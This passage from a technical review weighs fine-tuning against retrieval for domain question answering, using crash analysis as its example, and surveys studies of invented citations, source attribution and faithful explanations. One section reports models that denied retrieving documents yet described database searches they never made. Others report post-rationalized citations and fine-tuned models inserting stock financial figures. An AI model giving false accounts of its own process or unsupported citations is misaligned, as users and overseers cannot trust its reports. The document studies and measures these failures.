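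Doll and colleagues then did their own continued pretraining on 5.1 billion words of medical text filtered from German web pages rather than journals. They merged each trained model with its original, blending the two sets of weights to restore its ability to follow instructions. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of exam-style questions.

| Model | Original | Trained and merged |
| --- | --- | --- |
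| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion weights | 71.9% | 74.9% |

The small models clearly improved. The large model's gain is less certain, because each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even after training, the better of the two small models scored almost 7 points below the untrained large one. Most of that gap came from the hardest set, 500 questions from medical exams, where the small model scored 54% and the large one 69%. The trained models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

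Other comparisons from 2026 are less favorable to medical training. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), two medical models beat their own base models by about 17% and 20% in relative terms, but Qwen3-8B, a general model, had the highest average. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version in both tests, and was more overconfident about it. According to the paper's analysis, tuning had hardly reorganized the model's internal knowledge but had put too much weight on the parts of the network that respond to jargon.

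Specialised training usually improves a model, especially a small one, but a newer or larger general model often does better still. For example, Prospero's gain of 10.7 points is smaller than the gap of almost 29 points between it and Claude Sonnet 5. A lab that spends a year building a specialist is also stuck with the base model it chose at the start.

### Training against searching

In the fusion study, the search tools helped only the weaker of the two general models tested. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, rose from 34.7 to 48.5 with one search tool and to 49.4 with another. GPT-5.4 went from 63.2 to 63.9 and 64.5, which is within the margin of error. Its training had presumably already covered most of what the searches found.

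Gemma 4 with a search tool therefore beat Prospero by 8 or 9 points without any training on fusion papers. This isn't a clean comparison of methods, because the two started from different base models and the team didn't report a run of Prospero with search. The result is still discouraging for anyone planning to spend months on training. The team recommends first testing what existing models know and how much retrieval helps them.

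Direct comparisons of training and retrieval disagree with each other:

- On medical licensing questions, *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compares a general and a medically tuned model, both with 4 billion weights, with and without passages from a textbook-style collection. The tuned model did significantly better than the general model with retrieval, and retrieval didn't significantly help either one.
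- On school-level science questions that require combining two facts, *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) reports only marginal gains from continued pretraining and about 30 points from retrieval. Supervised fine-tuning did best.
- On questions that require several research papers, *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models got slightly better grades from a language model without retrieval, perhaps because long passages confused them. But without retrieval nobody could verify their citations. Fine-tuning helped substantially, and a tuned model with 3 billion weights came close to one with 8 billion.

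The kind of question may explain much of this. A licensing exam question describes a patient, and a textbook passage about one disease doesn't show which disease the patient has, though practice on similar questions might help a model work that out. The school questions depend on specific facts, which retrieval can supply directly. Supervised fine-tuning probably has an advantage in all such tests, because its training examples tend to resemble the test questions. A lab with 226 papers and no labelled crashes doesn't have such examples.

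None of these is quite the test such a lab needs, which would fine-tune a model on a few hundred papers from one field, then compare how well the base and tuned models answer questions about those papers' specific findings, each with and without retrieval. The closest result is from Lin and colleagues, whose trained model matched one given the right document in its prompt, but only after training on billions of words of generated text, so for most labs, putting the document in the prompt is the obvious choice.

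Retrieval can also fetch things other than papers, such as the officer's narrative of the crash in question.

### When a specialized model makes sense

Some organizations can't send their data to an outside company. Doll and colleagues say they did their work because data protection rules make it impractical for hospitals to use large commercial models over the internet. Similar restrictions could apply to police reports or unpublished fusion experiments.

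But this is an argument for running a model locally, and a local model doesn't have to be specialised. Inkling Small, which came second in the fusion test, has open weights, so anyone with the right hardware can run it themselves. Gemma 4 is open too, and a lab could connect it to a search tool for its own files. Specialised training becomes attractive when the hardware allows only a small model, because small models gained the most from it in Doll and colleagues' tests.

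The other good case for specialised training is a field that barely appears in general models' training data. Most of these models were trained on a good deal of text about fusion, and surely about wet roads too. The fusion team thinks specialised training will very likely matter for proprietary fields, whose documents never reached the internet, but their study couldn't test this.

In *HPC-LLM*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) combined fine-tuning with a search of manuals. They built an assistant for users of university supercomputers, who need to know the rules and hardware of a particular machine. They used QLoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on between 9,000 and 24,000 question-and-answer pairs, most of them written by another model, Qwen 2.5 14B. Both the model and the search run locally. They report that the assistant performs nearly as well as Qwen 2.5 14B and needs much less computing power.

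This is weaker evidence for fine-tuning than it sounds. All the models in the comparison could search the manuals, and the untuned Llama 3.1 8B wasn't among them, so the effect of the tuning is unknown. The overall score rewards similar wording and the use of supercomputing terms, not correctness, and a model tuned on thousands of supercomputing answers will naturally use those terms. The design also relies on retrieval to stay current. A program collects the manuals again every 24 hours, which updates the search results but not the tuned weights.

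For a lab with private documents, a local open model with search is therefore the sensible starting point. Fine-tuning is worth adding if it beats that combination on questions the lab cares about.

### General models still guess

General models know more, but they don't reliably admit what they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

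wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

so it covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's models were far more cautious. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had listed Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

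A guessing rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. The share of wrong answers is more useful to a user, and we can work it out for two models from the firm's other figures. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had 68% correct and a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. Its guessing rate was therefore roughly 70%, and about one in four of its full answers was wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% correct and 5% wrong, so about one in fourteen of its full answers was wrong.

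Carbon had less knowledge than Fable 5.1, but its caution would still make it the safer choice for someone who can't check the answers. The fusion test would have penalized this caution because refusals earn no points.

These are questions of fact with known answers, and the benchmark doesn't cover causes of individual events. A model may be even more likely to give an unsupported answer when a crash record lacks the decisive evidence, because there is always a plausible cause to name. A lab can run a small test of this by having investigators remove the evidence for the cause from a few dozen records, giving them to each candidate model, general or fine-tuned, and counting how often it replies that the record doesn't establish the cause.

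## Can the model name the papers behind its claims?

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't give a model a reliable way to name the paper a claim came from, though someone using a model trained on 226 road safety papers might expect it to. A model that guesses at a cause can also guess at a reference to support it.

Each training step makes a small change to the weights, and the next step adds its own change to the same weights. For a run of 180 steps, like the one in the freeway study,

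final weights = original weights + change 1 + change 2 + … + change 180

Training adds together the weight changes from all the papers and keeps only the total, which doesn't show how much each paper contributed. In the same way, a total of 100 can come from 60 and 40 or from 90 and 10. LoRA and QLoRA store the changes separately from the original weights, but they don't separate one paper's changes from another's. If the training pairs leave out the papers' titles, no training example contains both a finding and its source.

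The model can still produce a reference, because references follow an unusually rigid format. When asked for a source on wet pavement, it gives high probabilities to surnames that are common in road safety, then to a likely year, then to title words such as "effects" and "crash". If its training text contained a particular reference hundreds of times, that reference, correct in every detail, is probably the most likely sequence. If the text contained it once or never, the model still calculates a probability for every next token in the same way, and it still produces a complete reference.

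### What can be wrong with a citation

Citations can be wrong in several ways. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the first two examples below, both from published conference papers. The last example resembles the citations in the freeway study.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The work doesn't exist | "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", by "Alex Brown and James Wilson" | Search for the title in several databases |
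| The work exists, but the details are wrong | "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", a garbled version of a much longer title by the same authors | Compare the reference with the publisher's record |
| The work exists, but doesn't support the claim | A study of how speeding affects injuries, cited to show that speeding causes crashes | Read the work |

It isn't always clear whether a reference is invented or a garbled version of a real one. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dental journal had cited a publication under his name that he didn't recognize. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. Researchers who count invented references have to decide whether to include such cases, which is one reason the rates they report differ.

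Unsupportive works are probably the most dangerous for causal explanations, since the reference passes every check that doesn't involve reading the paper.

### Seventeen medical hypotheses

Nobody appears to have fine-tuned a model on a field's papers and then checked the references it gives for causal claims. The closest study, *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), tested eight general models on 17 hypotheses from earlier work on diabetic patients who return repeatedly to emergency rooms. One hypothesis was that poor circulation in the leg veins causes chronic foot ulcers. The study counted 11 hypotheses as supported and six as unsupported, based on the judgment of four clinicians.

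The model had to say whether the literature supports the hypothesis. If it answered "yes", it also had to list the three strongest papers, each with its link, exact title, exact abstract and a supporting quotation. Two people then checked everything by hand.

The models judged between 53% and 82% of the hypotheses correctly. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 65%, and five of the eight models got only one more hypothesis right than that. Most accepted every true hypothesis but rejected only one to three of the six false ones (a specificity of 0.17 to 0.50). A user who suggests a cause to such a model will usually get agreement, whether or not the cause is right.

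The references were much worse than the verdicts.

| Model | Correct verdicts (of 17) | Papers named | Real papers | Real papers that support the hypothesis | Correct links | Exact quotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Pro | 12 | 48 | 28 | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 48 | 26 | 18 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 46 | 17 | 9 | 14 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 45 | 14 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
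| Gemini Flash | 12 | 48 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 42 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen | 12 | 46 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral | 12 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 369 papers, 103 (28%) were real, and 67 (18%) were real and supported the hypothesis. The share of real papers ranged from zero to 58% across models. The study's text gives Qwen's 11% as the lowest share, but its counts show that none of Mistral's 46 papers existed. The share of correct links ranged from zero to 44%. Among the real papers, the share with an exact supporting quotation was 41% for GPT-4o and at most 4% for every other model.

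Llama 4 Maverick gave the most correct verdicts but named only one real paper that supported its hypothesis. A correct answer is therefore little evidence that its references are sound.

GPT-4o's results are inconsistent. If it listed three papers for each "yes", it must have answered "yes" at least 16 times to list 46 papers, yet the study reports that it missed almost half of the true hypotheses. Perhaps it also listed papers after some "no" answers.

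Ahmed and colleagues also asked the models whether they had retrieved any documents. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen and Mistral answered no. But when asked to explain how they had rejected a hypothesis, these models described searching databases such as PubMed with keywords. If their answer about retrieval was true, those searches never happened. Most of the models that reported retrieving documents named more real papers, but the study's only evidence of which models searched is their own reports.

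The test covered 17 hypotheses and mostly older models, so these percentages are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. They are more relevant to a small fine-tuned model such as the freeway model, which had eight billion weights. The smallest models in the test, Mistral and Qwen, had about 12 and 30 billion weights and named five real papers in total.

### How often do models invent references?

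In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, nearly all from 2025, for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. A program searched for every title, and half of the 331,809 references matched no real work. The unmatched share was 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. People checked 400 of the unmatched references and confirmed that 98% were wrong.

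The results are consistent with the idea that models reproduce references that appeared often in their training data and make up the rest. When the researchers repeated a request, famous papers kept coming up, while invented ones tended to change. The share of invented references also rose with the claimed year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. It varied by research area and by model too. In hardware architecture, DeepSeek invented 9% of its references and Grok 4 invented 99%.

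Asking for 30 references at once probably inflates these rates, because the model has to fill the list. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5 never invented a complete reference, even when the researchers tried to make it do so, although it regularly gave wrong authors and invalid identifiers. Web search may explain part of the difference, but Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from turning on search.

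Differences in the type of request also make it hard to see a trend over time. Walters and Wilder found in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023) that GPT-4 invented 18% of the references in short literature reviews, compared with 51% for GPT-5 in the later test. It seems unlikely that GPT-5 did worse just because it had learned less.

Models often get citation details wrong even when the paper is real and they can search for it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash web search and the titles and authors of 931 real papers, and asked them for full bibliographic entries. The models got 84% of the fields right but only 51% of the entries entirely right. Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited ones,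 so the models apparently still relied on memory a good deal.

The errors cluster in some entries, partly because the models sometimes gave a different paper, with the wrong authors, title and journal. If errors had fallen at random over about eight fields per entry, only about a quarter of the entries would have had none (0.84⁸ ≈ 0.25).

Links are easier to check in bulk. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten commercial products that search the web. It counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the links were invented, though some of those pages may have existed without being archived. A longer list of sources was not necessarily more reliable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent, which runs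 many searches and writes a long report, gave 113 links per question and had the highest rate of invented links, while OpenAI's equivalent gave 41 and had a rate of 3.5%.

### Invented references in published papers

Some of these references end up in the literature. They are hard to count because a reference that matches no database may just be obscure or misprinted. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the share of unmatched references before language models came into wide use, and counted only the later excess over that share as invented. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal articles of PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. They estimate that these four collections gained about 147,000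 invented references in 2025.

Peer review catches few invented references. Zhao and colleagues found the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85% of those references were still there. A familiar name is not reassuring either. When invented references named real researchers, those researchers had published on average 69% more than the ones named in comparable genuine references.

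Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, confirmed every error by hand, and found that 1.07% of the papers had at least one invalid reference. The rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. People also make such errors and copy them from each other. One faulty reference appeared in 16 papers. In a smaller comparison of four computing conferences, Bienz and colleagues found no untraceable references in papers from 2021, but found 38 in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025.

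A lab that trains a model on whole articles also trains it on their reference lists. At the 2025 conference rate, about four of 226 new papers would contain an invalid reference, though the rate may differ in road safety journals.

### Training a model to name its sources

Can training preserve the link between a finding and its paper? Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, introduced a method for this:

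1. Give each document a unique identifier and insert it into the text.
2. Continue pretraining on this text, so that the model learns to predict the identifiers along with the words.
3. Fine-tune on questions about some of the documents, with the identifier after each answer.
4. When the model answers new questions, let it choose only from identifiers that exist.

They tried it with a model of 1.1 billion weights on 100,000 short documents about invented people. The model correctly answered 89% of questions about documents not used in the third step. It named the right document for 47% of those correct answers, so it got both right for about 42% of the questions.

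This required putting the identifier after every sentence, which made the training text about 80% longer. Putting it only at the end of each document mostly failed, because the model learned to predict the identifier from the whole document, while a question concerns a single fact. It worked better if the model first recited the rest of the document. Documents with more facts were harder to cite, which suggests that journal articles would be hard to cite too.

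Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved on to real documents in *Cite Pretrain*, using titles as identifiers. The table shows how a version of Qwen 2.5 with seven billion weights did on questions about scientific papers. Another model graded the answers, and a citation counted only if it named the paper the question came from.

| Training on the documents | Answer score (of 100) | Correct citations |
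| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.9 | 0.6% |
| Title added to each chunk of text | 65.7 | 2.4% |
| Title added after each fact | 62.4 | 2.5% |
| Active indexing | 66.6 | 32.6% |

Adding the identifier after each fact, which worked on the invented people, hardly helped here. Active indexing, the new method, adds two kinds of generated questions. Some name a paper and ask about its content, such as "According to this paper, how does wet pavement affect crashes on urban freeways?" Others draw on several papers, and their answers include the titles. This trains the model both to recall what a given paper found and to name the paper behind a finding. The generated text was seven times as long as the original documents. For 226 papers, that would be roughly 13 million tokens, which a university group could afford.

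Two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. Some of the cited papers may have supported the answer anyway, but those that didn't could be harder to spot than invented ones, since the titles are all real.

The answer scores barely changed, even compared with the model that hadn't trained on the documents. That model probably already knew most of the answers, perhaps from seeing some of the same papers in pretraining. The new training then taught it which title goes with which answer. So a reader can use a correct title to find support for a claim, but the model may have learned the claim elsewhere.

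Naming the right paper would be harder in a narrow field like road safety, where titles look very much alike. In a separate test with invented documents, Huang and colleagues found that 56% of citations were correct when the right title closely matched the answer, compared with 40% when many other titles matched it better.

A lab that trains a model to name its sources should test whether it can name the source of its own answers, rather than whether it can identify a paper from its text. After repeated training on the same text with its titles, the share of documents a model could identify from their full text rose from 27% to 75%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answer fell from 8% to 6%. A model trained with active indexing scored 95% and 54% on the same two tests.

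### Searching first, then citing

Huang and colleagues got better citations by giving the model documents found by a good search program than by relying on its training, but the trained model did better when the search program was poor.

OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2, is a detailed example of the search approach. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe how it answers a question about the literature:

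1. A search program compares the question with over 230 million passages from 45 million open-access papers and picks the 100 closest. Keyword and web searches add more.
2. A second program reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant it is. The best ten go forward, with no more than three from any paper.
3. A language model drafts an answer with numbered citations, each of which refers to one of these passages.
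4. The model writes up to three comments on its draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises.
5. It then looks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and inserts a suitable passage number.

The model cites a number that leads to a record in the database, so it doesn't have to write the title or the authors' names. This makes an invented work very unlikely, but the number can still lead to a passage that doesn't support the claim.

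The table shows how well the citations supported the text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unsupported claims and unnecessary citations both lower the score.

| Model and subject | No search | Simple search | OpenScholar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, computer science | 0.0 | 26.1 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedicine | 0.0 | 38.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o, computer science | 0.1 | 31.1 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4o, biomedicine | 0.2 | 36.3 | 51.5 |

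Without search, GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its references. The Llama model in the last column had also been fine-tuned on 130,000 examples, many of which showed it how to write and revise answers from passages. Teaching a small model to do this may be a better use of fine-tuning than trying to store the findings of a few hundred papers in it.

Although OpenScholar scores only around 50, Asai and colleagues report that its citations are about as accurate as those of human experts. *Nature* published the work in February 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026). The researchers warn that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to Nature Asia (2026).

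### Why a supporting passage may not be the source

OpenScholar's last step adds citations to sentences the model has already written. A passage cited this way may support the sentence well, but it can't be the reason the model wrote the sentence, unless the model had drawn on that passage earlier without citing it.

The same thing can happen when the model writes the citation along with the sentence. Suppose someone asks why wet roads matter. Llama can answer from its original training that they lengthen stopping distances. If the prompt also contains a passage on stopping distances, the model can give the same answer and attach the passage's number. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model hadn't relied on the cited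 document.

A reader who only wants to know whether wet roads lengthen stopping distances may not care whether the model relied on the passage it cites or only attached it, since the passage supports the claim either way. The difference matters more when the evidence changes. If a journal retracts the paper and the lab removes it from the search collection, a model that relied on it should drop the claim, while one that only attached it will repeat the claim, probably with another citation. A lab can test this by deleting the passage or reversing its finding and asking again, much like changing one field of a crash record.

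### Checking references automatically

Programs can do much of the checking. Xu and colleagues built one that splits each reference into title, authors, year and journal. It then searches for the title in its own store of earlier results, then in academic databases, and finally on the web. If it finds no match, a language model splits the reference again, in case the program misread it, and the search restarts. A reference passes if its title is more than 90% similar to a real one.

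Suppose the similarity is one minus the number of single-letter edits divided by the length of the title. "Effects of wet pavement on crash frequency on urban freeways" has 60 characters, including spaces. Changing "urban" to "rural" takes three edits, so the similarity is 1 − 3/60 = 0.95. If only the urban paper exists, an invented rural one would pass. The authors' names don't affect the result, so a real title with the wrong authors also passes.

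The rule also flags valid references. The program flagged 2,530 references in the published conference papers, and when sixteen assistants searched more thoroughly for about a month, they found that about half were valid. A Google Scholar listing doesn't prove that a work exists, because Google Scholar also creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Xu and colleagues found one such entry for an article that the listed journal had never published.

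Language models are unreliable judges of whether references are valid. When Xu and colleagues gave the 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The only model that scored above 50% called nearly every reference invalid. The invalid references were hard to spot, since they had already passed peer review.

Models do better when they can check their links with a tool. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links, and let them replace bad ones before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but kept proposing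 links that the program had already flagged.

The best fix for wrong citation details is to copy the entry from an authoritative record. Rao and Callison-Burch had the models write an entry, then revise it against such a record in a separate step. The share of fully correct entries rose from 51% to 78%, and the revision made very few correct fields wrong. Doing both in one step gave smaller gains and introduced more new errors.

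A lab with its own collection can use a stricter rule. It can number its 226 papers, have the model cite only passages that a search program has supplied, let the program print the references from the stored records, and reject any citation outside the list. This mostly eliminates invented works and wrong details. A person who knows the field still needs to open each cited passage and check whether it supports the sentence.

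## Does the explanation fit the case and the model's own reasons?

An explanation's claims about a particular crash can be supported only by the case record, not by published papers. Someone who also wants to know why the model gave its answer needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that includes what produced the answer. An explanation can match the record in every detail and still leave that out.

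### Inference or invention?

A statement can go beyond the record without being a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on AI-written medical notes, separates legitimate clinical inference from fabrication. It cites a study that found hallucination rates of 15% to 35% in these notes, but argues that such studies usually count any departure from the source as an error.

The same distinction matters for crashes. If the record lists the road surface as "wet", then "the wet surface lengthened the stopping distance" adds only general knowledge about wet roads, whereas "the driver braked suddenly" adds an event. A checker can ask whether the statement would hold for nearly every crash with the same record. For a rear-end crash, "the driver was following too closely" is a borderline case because it would be true of many such crashes but not all, so it needs to be worded as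 "may have been following too closely".

### Stock figures in financial summaries

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can make a model depart from its source comes from finance. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) used QLoRA to fine-tune Mistral 7B on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial tasks such as summarizing. At 16 examples per step, this took about 63 steps, roughly a third as many as in the freeway study. They had the models summarize 240 texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from companies' annual reports. Half of the texts contained amounts, such as revenue in dollars, and the other half had none, though some of those included percentages.

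The table shows how often a detection program found an invented currency amount in the summary.

| Model | Texts without amounts | Texts with amounts | All texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 0.8% | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| Tuned on financial writing | 96.7% | 69.2% | 82.5% |
| Also tuned on financial questions and calculations | 90.0% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 98% for the last model, and the untuned model's counts (15 of 240) work out to 6.3%. But the untuned model's true rate was probably close to zero, because 14 of its 15 flagged summaries were of annual reports that contained amounts, and Li and Liu found that the program had flagged amounts the model copied correctly. The clearest comparison is therefore on the 120 texts without amounts, where the program flagged one of the untuned model's summaries and 116 from the model tuned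 on financial writing.

Many of the invented figures recurred across summaries. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the tuned model's summaries, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%. Neither appeared in any summary by the untuned model. The model with the extra training tended to use other figures, and half of its summaries contained "USD 1011 million".

According to one text, from an Nvidia report, data center revenue had grown by 142% because of demand for the company's computing platform. The untuned model repeated both the figure and the reason. The tuned model gave revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of $1,038 million, and a decline in operating income due to higher costs. It made up both the decline and its cause, and omitted the cause given in the text.

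The tuned model had probably learned that a financial summary contains a revenue figure, a growth rate and a cash flow, and it filled in whatever the text lacked. The problem may come more from small, uniform training sets than from fine-tuning in general. With 1,000 real and varied summaries, the damage might have been much smaller. But a lab that has one model write all its training pairs in one format runs a similar risk. Crash explanations also have standard elements, such as poor visibility, stopping distances and distraction. The "sudden braking or changing lanes without signaling" in the freeway study's second example may be a stock phrase of this sort.

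Li and Liu also tested whether the extra question-and-calculation training made things worse, or just the larger number of examples. They trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, to match the total for the model with the extra training. This version invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, compared with 90.8% for the model with the extra training, and Li and Liu attribute the 26-point difference to the questions and calculations. On the synthetic texts, however, the new version tended to repeat one sentence until it reached its length limit, which left it fewer chances to invent anything. Li and Liu write that the repetition doesn't affect their result, but it must, because it lowered the 64.6%. On texts without amounts, the model with the extra training did slightly better than the one tuned on financial writing. The harm from fine-tuning itself is much better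 established than any additional harm from the calculations.

A lab might miss the problem if it tested only how well the model extracts key points. The tuned model's average score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6 out of 5, but its score for extracting key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9.

Counting phrases is an easy way to look for stock content. Li and Liu suggest treating a specific figure as a warning sign if it appears in more than 10% of outputs regardless of the input. Many crashes do happen in the dark, so the lab should adjust this test by comparing how often a phrase appears when the record supports it and when it doesn't. If "reduced visibility" appears in 45% of explanations for crashes at night and 43% of those for crashes in clear daylight, the model is barely using the record.

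Claims without numbers are harder to check. Two people who checked a sample of the financial summaries agreed almost perfectly on invented currency amounts (kappa 0.88), but only moderately on implied claims such as "maintained stable debt levels" (0.45). Most claims in a crash explanation are of the second kind.

### Can training keep a model to the record?

Fine-tuning can also make a model stick more closely to a text, if the training examples reward it. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) used a detector to find unsupported statements in summaries of clinical notes, and had the model revise them. They then trained Llama and Gemma models to prefer the better versions. This substantially reduced hallucinations without making the summaries less fluent or relevant.

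The choice of examples seems to matter a great deal. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, measured it in two steps. They first asked a model with 1.5 billion weights factual questions without any text, and kept the 1,089 it answered correctly from memory. They then asked these again together with a text that gave a different answer, and calculated

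share following the text = answers from the text / (answers from the text + answers from memory)

| Further training | Share following the text |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55.8% |
| Ordinary questions, with no conflict between text and memory | 58.3% |
| Mostly questions where the text contradicts memory | 62.0% |
| Pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, with conflicts | 64.6% |

On questions similar to its training examples, the model trained on preference pairs improved far more, from 58.6% to 96.4%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers hardly changed the share. So training a model on crash records won't necessarily make it rely more on the record it is given. The training needs to include examples where the record contradicts the usual answer, such as a rear-end crash in which the brakes had failed.

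The freeway study's training pairs came from research papers and presumably contained no crash records. Such training could make a model pay less attention to the crash record it is given. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports a finding by Goyal and colleagues that a model relies more on its memory after training on many examples it can answer without the supplied text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three general training sets depend on text the user supplies, and suggests that models therefore learn to give such text less weight.

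Relying more on the supplied text also has drawbacks. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on exam questions in health, law, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight short documents, either relevant to the subject or from another subject. The models were then tested in two conditions, one with documents that supported the right answer and one with documents that pointed to a wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions was 18 to 43 points larger for models trained with relevant documents than for those trained with irrelevant ones. The models trained with relevant documents had learned to rely on the documents they were given, even misleading ones. They scored 2 to 6 points lower when tested without any documents.

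A model trained to follow police crash records will also repeat their mistakes, and Uddin and colleagues found a fair number of these. Following the record is still reasonable in most cases, because a person can correct a wrong field but can't correct a model's tendency to ignore the record.

### Changing one field at a time

The user can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing one input field at a time, as in the invented Saturday crash. If the model's answer changes, a faithful explanation should have named that field.

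Suppose a crash happened at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The driver was under the influence of alcohol, the road was wet, and there were roadworks nearby. The model's answer is "alcohol", and its explanation includes the claims that the wet surface lengthened the stopping distance and the roadworks narrowed the road. The user then makes four changes, starting each time from the original record.

| Change | New answer | Had the explanation named it? | Result |
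| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver's condition to normal | Inattention | Yes | A real influence, correctly named |
| Road surface to dry | Alcohol | Yes | No visible influence on the answer |
| Roadworks to none | Alcohol | Yes | No visible influence on the answer |
| Time to 2 p.m. on a Tuesday | Wet road | No | A hidden influence |

The explanation is right about alcohol but leaves out the hour, and without the hour the model would have named the road as the cause. The explanation may mention the wet surface and the roadworks only because crash explanations usually do, or these details may have had a small effect that didn't change the answer. With an open model, the lab can check for such an effect by comparing the probability of "alcohol" before and after each change.

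Some precautions make the test more reliable. The same record can produce different answers on different runs, so running the unchanged record perhaps 20 times first shows how often that happens. Changing related fields together avoids implausible records, such as a dry road in heavy rain. It can also reveal reliance that separate changes miss. If the record has "yes" for both speeding and aggressive driving, changing either one alone may leave the answer the same because the other still supports it, even though the model relied on both.

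Results from many records give two rates. Suppose a lab makes 400 changes, and 80 of them alter the answer. If the explanations named the changed field in 52 of those 80 cases, they disclosed 65% of the influences the test found. A model could reach 100% by listing every field every time, so the lab also needs to know how often the named fields mattered. If the explanations named the changed field in 150 of the 400 cases, the answer changed in only 52 of those 150, or 35%.

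The test is more limited when the record has no field for the model's answer, as with inattention in the freeway study. The user can't change details the record leaves out, such as a phone call, but can still find out which fields lead the model to answer "inattention" and whether the explanation mentions them.

### Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Asking for the reasoning first makes influence possible but doesn't guarantee it.

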